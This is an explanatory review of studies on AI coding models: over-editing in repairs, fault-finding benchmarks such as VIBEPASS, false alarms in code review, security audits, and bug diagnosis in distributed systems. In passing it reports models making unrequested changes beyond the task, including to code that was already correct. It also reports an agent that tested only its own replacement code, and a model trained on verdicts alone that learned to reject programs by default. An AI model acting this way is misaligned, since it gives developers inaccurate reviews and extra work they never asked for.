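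In the inspected sample, 16.5% of the passing repairs had imperfect recall. In most of these cases, the fix was correct but the matching procedure missed it. In others, the bug had several equally small fixes, or two bugs had merged into one. The paper says that recall is accurate for over 97.5% of the data, but the missed fixes can't have been counted as errors in that figure. The scores of models that rewrite heavily are therefore somewhat too low, though probably not by enough to explain a 32-point difference in precision.

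The bugs were chosen to suit small repairs. They have known local fixes and are meant to be independent of each other. If two bugs interact, a larger edit may be better, and these results don't show how well models recognize such cases.

To check whether the bugs looked realistic, the researchers mixed 100 of them with 100 from DebugBench and asked experts which had occurred naturally. The experts were right 55% of the time, close to chance. But GPT-4 planted the bugs in DebugBench, so the test compared two sets of artificial bugs and can't show that either set resembles the mistakes programmers make.

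### Habit or inability?

Zhu, Lim and Kan tested how much adding one clause to the prompt could reduce unnecessary rewriting. They made one or two small changes to each of 400 BigCodeBench solutions, so that the smallest repair was known. The functions averaged about ten lines. They asked the model to fix and complete each function, with and without the added clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

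The study measured excess editing as the share of a function's tokens (the individual words and symbols of the code) that the model changed, minus the share that the known repair would change. A score of 0 means the model changed no more of the function than the known repair would.

Without the clause, the average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function. With the clause, it fell to 0.131, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 without extra reasoning, which already made small edits, went from 0.070 to 0.056. More reasoning didn't reliably make edits smaller.

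In one case without the clause, the function had a single off-by-one error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. A one-line fix passed the same five tests. Across five leading models, 64% of the largest passing repairs added broad checks or fallbacks of this kind, and 63% solved part of the task again in a different way. A user might welcome some of these additions in a new program, but in a small repair they are extra code to review.

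Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that models over-edit by default, not because they are unable to avoid it. Zhu, Chai and colleagues interpret a similar effect less favorably, attributing much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision to following instructions rather than to any awareness of its edits. But Gemini 2.5 Pro can make precise repairs when asked, so its 40-point drop under free prompting is good evidence that it over-edits by default rather than from inability.

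The evidence is less clear for GPT-5.1-Codex, which had low precision even when told to edit minimally. In the other study, too, the added clause removed only about a third of the excess editing. The rest could be a habit that one instruction can't override, or the model may not have located the bug and changed more code to be safe.

Precision scores can't separate these explanations, because a model may locate the faulty line exactly and still tidy up the lines around it. A training experiment offers some evidence for habit. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for precise edits as well as for passing tests. Its precision rose from 49.8% to 79.2%, and its pass rate rose from 72.9% to 79.3%. Some of the gain in precision may come from getting better at finding bugs, though, since the model also fixed more of them.

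### Newer models and correct programs

Models from the second half of 2026 still made unnecessary edits, though fewer than earlier models. Zhan and colleagues tested several on 1,205 PDB programs and instructed them to change as little as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 86.1% of tasks with 61.5% precision and edited 4.1 lines on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 82.0% with 53.5% precision and edited 5.2 lines.

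The models were also asked to fix 1,512 programs that had no known bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol left only 48% of them unchanged, and 9.3% of the programs it returned failed their tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 31% unchanged, and 13.4% of those it returned failed.

The request was misleading, however, because it implied that each program needed fixing. When the researchers told the models to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if they found none, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 74% of the programs alone, up from 40%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left 49% alone, up from 22%. A developer who asks "is there a bug here?" instead of "fix this bug" may avoid many, but not all, needless changes.

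### Are agents' changes to real projects too large?

Results from real projects are more favorable to the models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026) examined 7,660 successful changes by coding agents using 18 models. Most of the changes, 6,728, came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. On these tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers had. But of the edits that were unnecessary or that the task's tests couldn't judge, only 21% were to code, while 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation. Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

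To check whether code was needed, the researchers divided each change into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in an agent's change were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Under a stricter check, which also compared how the program behaved on other inputs, agents did 4.5 points worse than developers. Together, these results suggest that agents and developers are close.

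This is consistent with the low precision scores because the two studies measure different things. Goel and colleagues count a whole block as needed if the tests fail without it, so they can't detect unnecessary lines inside a necessary block. They also merge edits separated by only one unchanged line. Their method would therefore treat the ten-line repair of the warmest-day function as one block and score it 100%, while PDB's would score it 20%.

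The unneeded code was rarely harmless. Most of the unneeded blocks were tested on further inputs, and 89% of those changed what the program did, for example by raising an error where it had not raised one before. The final changes almost never contained debugging leftovers, such as temporary print commands. The models wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, so a cleanup step that removes only debugging leftovers would miss nearly all of it.

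## Can a model find a fault that no test has exposed?

A model repairing a known bug can start from a failing test, or has at least been told that a bug exists. Someone reviewing new code often has neither advantage. The code runs and passes its tests, and the reviewer has to work out whether some untried input would break it.

In early 2025, models were poor at finding faults that no test had exposed. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) asked leading models for inputs that would break 324 subtly wrong solutions to algorithmic problems. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which could solve up to half of the problems, judging by their contest ratings. The study concluded that finding an input that breaks a wrong solution can be harder for a model than writing a correct one.

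### What a test has to do to expose a fault

The function below should report whether two room bookings clash. Times are whole hours from 0 to 24, and every booking ends later than it starts. A booking that ends at 11 doesn't clash with one that starts at 11.

```
def clash(start_a, end_a, start_b, end_b):
    return start_a <= end_b and start_b <= end_a
```

Both comparisons should be "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". The function correctly identifies 9–11 and 10–12 as clashing and 9–10 and 13–14 as not clashing. It fails only when one booking starts exactly when the other ends, which happens in 4,600 of the 90,000 possible pairs, or about 5%. Ten tests picked at random would therefore miss the fault 59% of the time.

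A fault-triggering test is a valid input, with its correct output, on which the faulty program gives a wrong answer. Let F be the faulty program and R a correct program for the same problem. A test with input x and expected output y is fault-triggering if x is valid and

R(x) = y and F(x) ≠ y

Here are four tests that a model might propose for the booking function:

| Bookings | Expected answer | Valid input? | Expected answer correct? | Do F and R differ? |
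|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–9 and 10–12 | No clash | No | – | – |
| 9–11 and 10–12 | Clash | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9–11 and 11–12 | Clash | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9–11 and 11–12 | No clash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last one is fault-triggering. The test above it uses the right input, but the faulty function also answers "clash" and so passes.

The same definition applies to larger software. In Microsoft's *TestExplora*, a benchmark of 2,389 tasks from 482 code repositories, the model has to write a test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it.

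### VIBEPASS

In *VIBEPASS* (March 2026), Bansal, Jiao and colleagues gave 12 models 173 faulty programs and asked them to write a test that triggers the fault in each one. The programs attempt problems from LiveCodeBench, and the researchers kept only problems that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had mostly failed to solve. Language models, including five of the 12 tested, wrote the faulty programs, which run without crashing but give wrong answers on some of the official tests. The typical program passed 71% of these tests, though a quarter of the programs passed 43% or fewer. The most common mistakes were missed edge cases (32%), wrong conditions (28%) and off-by-one errors (27%).

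For R, Bansal and colleagues used a human-written solution that passed every official test. They told the models that the program contained a bug. They describe the task as raw reasoning and don't mention giving the models any way to run code.

On average, 86.4% of the proposed inputs were valid, and for 78.1% of programs the expected output was also right. But only 63.8% of the inputs made the faulty and correct programs differ, and 61.3% of the tests were fault-triggering. When a model found an input that revealed the fault, it almost always gave the right output, so the main difficulty was finding the input.

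Weak models had the most trouble with this step. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed valid inputs for 89.6% of the programs but exposed only 26.0% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, exposed 79.8%, and most of its failures were due to the 15.6% of its inputs that were rejected as invalid. Some of those may have been wrongly rejected, because GPT-5 mini wrote the programs that checked validity and the researchers confirmed only that these accepted the official tests. Inputs that trigger faults are often unusual.

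*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) offers some evidence about why models miss faults. It examined the mistakes 14 models made when checking programs for problems such as arithmetic overflow. In 44% of the missed faults, the model never considered the input or path that triggers the problem. In another 27%, it correctly described how the fault works but then concluded that there was no fault. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the mistakes, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

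Bansal and colleagues also ran a version in which the model first had to decide whether there was a bug. The models called 71.4% of the programs faulty, and for 49.9% of the programs they also gave a test that triggered the fault. With this added step, Opus 4.6's score fell only from 79.8% to 75.1%, while GPT-5 nano's fell from 52.0% to 17.9%.

Telling a model that a fault exists doesn't seem to make up for its failure to recognize the fault unaided. When told about the faults, the models exposed 71.2% of those they had recognized unaided, but only 33.6% of those they had missed.

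All 173 programs were faulty, so the 71.4% does not measure accuracy. A model that called every program faulty would score 100%. The 49.9% is more informative, since such a model would still have to produce a working test. But it partly depends on how readily each model reports a fault, and VIBEPASS has no correct programs on which to measure false alarms.

### Is exposing a fault harder than writing the program?

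The models also wrote programs for the same 76 problems from scratch. The table gives the success rates for eight of the 12 models. The last column shows the results when the model was told that the program was faulty but had no failing test.

| Model | Writes the program | Exposes the fault when told of it | Decides there is a fault and exposes it | Repairs the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 68.8 | 48.0 | Not reported |
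| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4 | 60.7 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 26.0 | 15.6 | 45.7 |
| Mean of all models tested | 63.1 | 61.3 | 49.9 | 58.6 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that finding faults is the bottleneck and doesn't scale with general coding ability, but their results give this limited support. When the models knew there was a bug, the average gap between their writing and fault-exposing scores was under two percentage points, and six of the 12 models scored higher on exposing faults. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.80, or 0.64 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so models that were better at writing also tended to be better at exposing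 faults.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 23-point gap is much too large to be chance. Opus 4.6's six-point gap in the other direction could easily be chance, because the writing score rests on 76 problems and each experiment was run once. The table shows most clearly that you can't rank models as reviewers by how well they write code.

The choice of problems also affects the comparison. Keeping only problems that older models failed on lowers the writing scores, which helps explain why most of those scores are below the 90% or more that leading models reach on some standard coding benchmarks. The choice may also favor writing over debugging, because the problems date from May 2023 to April 2025 and newer models may have seen published solutions in training. Having seen a solution would help a model write a program more than it would help it find the mistake in an unfamiliar one.

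Repair was about as hard as writing. The 11 models with repair results averaged 58.6% on repair and 60.4% on writing, with five doing better at repair and six at writing. Starting from scratch would have worked about as well, so a program that already passed most of the tests seems to have helped the typical model little. The comparison is approximate, because the repair success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a set of 200 programs better than one of 173.

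### Why writing a test first often made repair worse

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, a failing test usually didn't make a bug easier to fix. They compared repair without a test to two other conditions. In one, the model wrote its own test and then repaired the program in the same answer. In the other, it received a test from the earlier experiment, whether or not that test exposed the fault. According to Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a web summary of the study, the same model had written the supplied test.

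| Model | No test | Writes its own test first | Receives an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 66.8 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4 | 64.5 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Mean of 11 models | 58.6 | 51.8 | 55.9 |

Salesforce's explanation is that the model relies on a test that misses the fault, and so changes the wrong part of the program. Suppose a model wrongly gives "no clash" as the expected result for bookings at 9–11 and 10–12. The booking function correctly returns "clash", but the model will look for a mistake in how it handles overlapping bookings, and may break code that works.

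The researchers checked this by looking only at programs for which both tests exposed the fault, typically 89 per model. The models repaired 63.9% of these without a test and 64.2% after writing their own. Writing a test that exposed the fault made little difference, so most of the damage probably came from programs on which a test had missed the fault. When given a test that exposed the fault, the models repaired only 57.8%, a drop that misleading tests can't explain. Perhaps they fixed only the case in the test and not the underlying mistake, though the published results don't confirm this.

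The effect of writing a test first also varied widely between models. Three Gemini models accounted for about three quarters of the net loss, while three of the 11 models improved. Some models may have done worse because they had to write both a test and a repair in one answer.

### What happens when some of the code is correct?

In other studies, models also reviewed correct programs, and they made a different kind of mistake by rejecting some of them. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to review hardware descriptions written in Verilog. Each of the 114 designs had a correct version and a faulty version, and the model saw one at a time. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faults, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

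Three of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, were also in VIBEPASS, where they failed to report 20 to 26% of the faults. In the hardware study they missed only 1 to 3%, but rejected 5 to 15% of the correct designs. The settings and languages differ, but the most likely reason for the different miss rates is that VIBEPASS deliberately selected difficult bugs.

The source of a bug also affects how often reviewers miss it. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared real mistakes made by language models with faults planted by changing a single operator. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Near-perfect scores on planted faults may therefore somewhat overstate a model's ability to find real ones, even in the same code.

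In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found far more false alarms in ordinary software. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, short Python programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. On average, the models rejected 42% of the programs labeled correct, and 61% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six newer models. Scored the same way, GPT-6 Luna rejected 15% and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 20%. Farrag also found many of the labels unreliable. One of the original test sets defined its checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones.

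After removing programs with doubtful labels, Farrag had 612 Python and Java programs labelled faulty and 424 labelled correct. The models missed only about 1% of the faulty programs. Farrag then checked the programs that the models had flagged despite a "correct" label, and found that 79 of the 424 were faulty. One of them should return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

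Many of these programs are reference solutions from well-known benchmarks and had passed the strongest public tests. In one round of checking, Farrag confirmed 39 new faults. For 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. This is direct evidence that current models can find faults that tests have missed. It doesn't show how often they do, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that a model had rejected and so would have missed most faults that every model overlooked.

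With the labels corrected, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. If only 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, a model asked for all three would flag about 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong. Acting on a wrong warning can break working code. Of 121 proposed fixes to programs that Farrag still considered correct, 35 failed their tests or didn't run.

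Being able to run code doesn't help a model confirm a fault if it runs only its own fix. In a side experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Running the original program on the suspicious input would have shown whether the reported fault was real.

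### Programs that had passed the standard tests

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 on faults that a contest site's tests had missed. Its hard set contains 1,046 programs that passed the site's standard tests but failed on an input that another user later found. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 found a breaking input for 67.1% of these programs, and the best score was 77.0%. Models had to supply only the input because a reference solution provided the correct output.

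Tools helped smaller models considerably. Qwen3.6-35B broke 10.9% of the hard programs without tools and 31.5% when it could run code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 22.0% to 49.4%. A model with a sandbox can try many inputs and keep one that gives a suspicious result, instead of predicting which one will fail.

This set, like VIBEPASS, contains only faulty programs, so Deng and colleagues built a second one with 900 programs, a third of them correct. On its harder part, Opus 4.8 judged 82.4% of the programs correctly and the best model 90.8%. Rejecting every program would score 66.7%, slightly more than Qwen3.6-35B scored without tools. A model also learned something close to this shortcut when they rewarded it only for its verdicts, on training data in which 85% of programs were faulty. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

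Some faults have no single input that exposes them. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) had nine models write statistical programs, which describe a random process that could have produced the data. Such a program can run and pass its unit tests while assuming the wrong kind of randomness, and the mistake shows only when someone compares its predictions with many observations. Depending on the model, 79 to 89% of the programs ran. A statistical check flagged between 15% (Claude) and 47% (GPT-4o mini) of those that ran.

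### Security flaws

Security reviews are the best-known case where models seem better at finding faults than avoiding them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found at least one flaw in 55.8% of 3,500 programs from seven models. For some flaws, they used the Z3 solver to prove that a harmful input exists.

A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program should reserve 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the result wraps around to 4, which is enough space for only one number. The program then writes the remaining numbers, more than a billion of them, past the end of that space.

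In a study reported in April 2026, Blain and Noiseux asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each to do a security review of programs it had written. All 89 programs had proven flaws, and the models recognized 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its programs, and GPT-4o recognized 12 of its 18.

The 78.7% and 55.8% that the paper contrasts come from different sets of prompts and measure different things. A better comparison uses the 50 prompts behind the review experiment. On these, 64.8% of programs had a flaw, compared with 60.8% when the instructions asked for secure code. So mentioning security helped the models very little when they were writing, yet they recognized most of the proven flaws when reviewing.

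That difference may be smaller than it looks. The review included no safe programs, so a model that labels all code vulnerable would get a perfect score, and Mistral Large may have got its 17 out of 17 that way. The proofs for memory flaws also assume 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the example above wouldn't overflow. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checker. All five models are also old.

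Audits using AI models have since found serious flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that on October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws found in such audits. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, credited an OpenAI model with the discovery.

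According to the PHP Foundation's account in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), a review by AI companies first drew serious attention to both flaws in August. A 2024 security audit had already found one of them, but the PHP team had struggled to agree on a fix, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's machine. For that flaw, the AI review mainly got people to take a known weakness seriously.

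The PHP case shows that models can help find important faults in code that people have used and tested for decades. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because news reports don't cover the flaws that the audits missed or the false alarms that people had to sort through.

### When does review do better than writing?

The writer of a program has to get every input right, while a reviewer needs only one input that breaks it. This gives the reviewer an advantage when a fault exists and someone can run the program to confirm it. The advantage disappears when the program is correct, because failing to find a breaking input doesn't prove that there is none. A reviewer is also more likely to find a fault when the kind of fault is known in advance, as in a security audit, than when it is an edge case nobody has thought of.

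Review can be worthwhile even if a model is no better at reviewing code than at writing it. Suppose 70% of a model's programs are correct and a reviewer exposes half of the faulty ones, which is about the VIBEPASS average when the model has to decide for itself. If people discard every program with a confirmed fault, 82% of the remaining programs will be correct. If the reviewer exposes 75% of the faulty programs, as Opus 4.6 does, the figure rises to 90%. These figures assume that someone checks each expected output, so no correct program is discarded, and that the reviewer is as good with these programs as with those in VIBEPASS. The second assumption may not hold if the same model writes and reviews the programs and misreads the task the same way both times.

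A developer can check a model's answer more easily by asking for an input on which the code fails than by asking whether the code is right. Running the input takes seconds, and if the program handles it correctly, the developer can dismiss that warning. With only a verdict, the developer has to decide whether to believe it.

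## Can coding agents diagnose failures in large software systems?

The near-perfect fault-finding scores of October 2026 were for short programs with precise descriptions. A large software system can have millions of lines of code across many components, and the person reporting a failure often knows only that something went wrong.

*Inquest* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,001 bug reports from 27 projects, all for bugs that developers later fixed. Every report contained log messages, which a program writes to record what it is doing as it runs. Only 30% contained a stack trace, and 49% named none of the files that the fix changed.

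A stack trace can also point to the wrong place. In one of these reports, Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, had wrongly marked a disk as offline. The trace listed the code that had tried to use a closed file, but that code was correct. A mistake in a different source file allowed Kafka to delete a log while still writing it to disk.

Timing also makes failures harder to diagnose in distributed systems, where several processes, often on different machines, coordinate by sending messages. A bug may appear only if a timeout expires just before a reply arrives. The same code can work on one run and fail on the next, so an agent can't always reproduce the failure to test its ideas about the cause.

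An earlier test used real projects but avoided most of these difficulties. In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted 22 kinds of errors in code files from 63 GitHub projects in eight languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, gave the right line number for 11% of syntax errors and 7% of logic errors. In files with two to four errors, it located at least one 25% of the time and all of them 0.1% of the time.

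These scores probably understate how often the model found the error. It identified the right kind of syntax error 54% of the time, which is hard to do without locating the error, so some of the wrong answers may come from miscounting lines. Each task supplied only the faulty file, so the models didn't have to search a whole project.

### A ZooKeeper bug from symptom to cause

ZooKeeper keeps a small database identical on several servers, one of which acts as the leader. Each server holds the database in memory. It saves occasional snapshots to disk and records every change in a log so it can rebuild the database after a restart.

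Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDebug-Bench*, use a bug called ZooKeeper-2845 as their main example. The symptom was that one server had data that the others lacked. With three servers, A, B and C, it happens like this:

1. C is the leader and writes a new change to its log, but the change hasn't reached C's in-memory database.
2. A and B restart before they receive the change. They form a new majority without it.
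3. C shuts down its old role and rejoins the group. It keeps its in-memory database instead of reloading it from disk. That database lacks the change, so it matches the others, and C receives no corrections.
4. C later restarts and rebuilds its database from disk. This time it replays the log, including the change.
5. C now has an entry that A and B don't have.

The developers had made servers keep the in-memory database on purpose, in an earlier update meant to shorten the interruption during leader elections.

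The labeled cause is four lines in the function that shuts a server down, but the bug report discusses elections, snapshots and log replay, which makes the code that elects leaders and synchronizes servers the obvious place to start. GPT-5.3-Codex began two of its attempts with similar searches for the retained database. In one, it then read the synchronization code and blamed that. It found the cause in the other after also searching for "clear" and "shutdown" and opening the shutdown function.

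Adding a check during synchronization could reduce the symptom, but C would still keep a database that didn't match its own log. The boundary between cause and symptom isn't perfectly clear, though. One excerpt in the paper labels a second block as faulty, in the code that coordinates the servers, so an agent that blamed that code may have been partly right.

### Naming the faulty code

DistDebug-Bench, released in November 2026, contains 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems. The agent receives the bug report, any attached logs or traces, and the code from before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but it doesn't write a fix. For each bug, three annotators studied the developers' fix and marked the causal blocks, leaving out cleanup and extra safety checks.

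The main score, block coverage, is the share of the marked blocks that the agent found. Block precision is the share of the blocks it named that were correct. The table shows scores, averaged over three attempts per bug, for six of the 13 models that Jiang and colleagues ran with the same simple agent software.

| Model | Files found | Block coverage | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 | 46.0 |
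| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini | 64.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 |

The top three models are too close to rank, since the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's block coverage runs from 66% to 79%. They found most of the right files, but more than half of the blocks they named weren't part of the labeled cause, so a developer would still have to work out which ones mattered. GPT-6 Astra named 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, while the average bug has 1.8.

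The wording of the bug report made a large difference. On bugs without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 94.8% when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% on the 42 bugs whose reports named no faulty function, file or class. The hardest group had reports with no such names and a stack trace that began in a different component from the cause. Of the 17 combinations of model and agent software, 12 scored below 40% on this group, which had only seven bugs.

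Jiang and colleagues attribute many failures to "tunnel vision", in which an agent settles on an early explanation and keeps building on it. In 26 of the 124 runs they examined, which covered two kinds of agent, the final diagnosis named neither of the first two source files the agent opened. Nine of those 26 runs succeeded, compared with 71 of the other 98. Tunnel vision would produce this pattern, but so would differences in task difficulty, because an agent that opens the right file immediately has no reason to name a different one in its diagnosis.

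Pairs of attempts by the same model on the same bug are better evidence, since the difficulty is the same. In one attempt at another ZooKeeper bug, the model Hunyuan3 searched the servers' logs for messages about elections and blamed the wrong component. In a second attempt, it searched the same logs for errors and exceptions and found the faulty function. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they show how an early search can determine the outcome but not how often it does.

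Some answers that scored zero may have been reasonable. Jiang and colleagues inspected 20 diagnoses in which GPT-5.4 found none of the marked blocks. In four, the model explained the failure correctly but pointed to a different place where a programmer could have intervened. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

They also had two models review a larger sample of missed blocks. Average coverage would rise by 2.3 points if they counted an answer as right only when both models accepted it, and by 7.2 points if they relied on GPT-6 Astra alone. The true scores are therefore probably a little higher than the published ones.

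### What logs and traces add

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) measures how much extra evidence helps an agent repair a bug. It contains 60 historical bugs from 13 distributed systems, grouped by how widely an agent has to reason to find the cause. Ten models tried to repair each bug twice, first with only the code and a description of the symptom, then with one to three short files of debugging information as well, such as logs, stack traces or a record of the program's state.

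The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed a hidden test, averaged over the ten models.

| What the agent has to reason about | Bugs | Symptom only | With added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination between servers and the timing of events | 31 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| The state of several processes | 15 | 48.0 | 62.7 |
| One process and the input that triggers the bug | 14 | 67.9 | 77.1 |

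The added information helped most on the bugs that required the widest reasoning. On those 31 bugs, it turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. GLM 4.7's success rate rose from 9.7% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best without the information, rose from 51.6% to 64.5% and used 61% fewer tokens. All ten models predate the second half of 2026, so newer ones may need less help.

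In one ZooKeeper bug, recovering from a crash could leave data with the wrong access permissions. Only one of the ten models fixed the bug when given just the symptom. All ten fixed it when they were also given the permission table from after the recovery. They had already explored the relevant code, but the table's contents were very hard to work out from the code alone.

Accurate information can also mislead. Kvrocks, a database, had a bug in which the main server stopped sending updates when another server received them too slowly. The main server then kept its log of changes for longer and longer, which filled the disk. The added information showed that the data had grown past the test's limit of 512 MB, which happens to also be Kvrocks' default limit for its log.

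Claude Opus 4.6 kept returning to that number. It worked out the real mechanism about two thirds of the way through its run, but later dismissed it and changed the log settings instead. Without the added information, it had taken 49 steps to repair the part that sends updates, and the repair passed the test.

Yan and colleagues can't say how much of the overall gain came from logs and traces, because some of the files also contained notes on the code, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The notes couldn't include the fix or point to it directly, but one published example cites a range of lines and describes what they do, which is closer to a partial diagnosis than to a log. Testing each kind of file separately would show whether logs and traces are enough on their own.

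Sehgal and colleagues took a different approach. Inquest, the system they published in November 2026, uses a fixed procedure to search for the cause, with Qwen3.8-27B making a few of the decisions:

1. Ordinary software groups the log messages, finds the lines of code that printed them, and looks up the files that developers changed to fix similar bugs in the past.
2. The model picks the most promising files from the resulting list.
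3. It reads each file separately and decides whether the file causes the failure, only detects it, or is unrelated.
4. If a file only detects the failure, the software finds the code that calls it, and the model examines that too.
5. The model ranks the files, and the system lists the most suspicious functions in each.

The fourth step is meant for cases like the Kafka bug, where the trace lists only the code that ran into the problem.

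For 68.6% of 26,544 reports, the file Inquest ranked first was one that the fix had changed. The figure was 83.3% when the report named such a file and 52.8% when it didn't. A simpler search without a language model reached 41.2% overall.

Sehgal and colleagues also tested an agent with the same model, initial evidence and tools as Inquest, but let it choose its own next steps. It found files almost as well as Inquest (67.9%), but ranked a changed function first only 39.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for Inquest. Inquest's fixed procedure therefore helped mainly with finding the right place within a file.

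Both systems had the logs, so this comparison doesn't measure what the logs contributed, and the researchers never ran Inquest without them. Reports with a stack trace were no easier for Inquest, which ranked a changed file first for 66.5% of them, compared with 70.8% of reports with neither a trace nor a recognizable log line. Traces may still be useful, because the two groups of reports may involve different kinds of bugs.

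### Finding a bug by using the application

All of these tests start after someone has noticed a failure. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) also requires the agent to notice the failure. It uses 200 open-source web applications, each with one real bug that appears only after a series of user actions. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the application, a browser and a one-sentence request, such as to find and fix issues with board sharing.

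That application is Focalboard, a tool for organizing projects on shared boards. When a user shares a board with a colleague, the board should appear in the colleague's sidebar, but it doesn't. To see the bug, the agent has to create a board, share it, log out and log in as the second user. The bug occurs because Focalboard saves the new membership but never adds the board to the new member's default list.

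A separate agent grades each repair by following written instructions in the browser. One test checks whether the bug is gone, and another checks that nearby features still work. Yao and colleagues tried this method on the original faulty applications and on the developers' fixes, and it gave the right result at least 99% of the time.

The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, passed both tests on 59.0% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed both on 56.5%. The table shows how far runs by 14 of the agents got on average. A run counts at a stage only if it also reached every earlier stage.

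| Stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behavior | 50.0% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% |
| Passed the test for the bug | 41.0% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

Most failures came before the repair. Half of all runs ended without the agent identifying the faulty behavior, while only about 3% failed between identifying the cause and passing the test for the bug. When agents identified the cause, they passed that test 94% of the time.

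Agents that saw a failure didn't always fix it. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all saw the second user's empty sidebar in Focalboard. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognized the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 decided the empty sidebar was intended, because the project's existing tests didn't require the sidebar to change.

The model GPT-5.6 Luna judged the first three stages by reading each run alongside a description based on the developers' fix. The researchers report an accuracy check for the browser tests but not for these judgments. The main results also suggest that the stage figures miss some successes. Whichever 14 of the 15 agents are counted, their average pass rate is at least 46.9%, yet only 40.8% of runs completed every stage.

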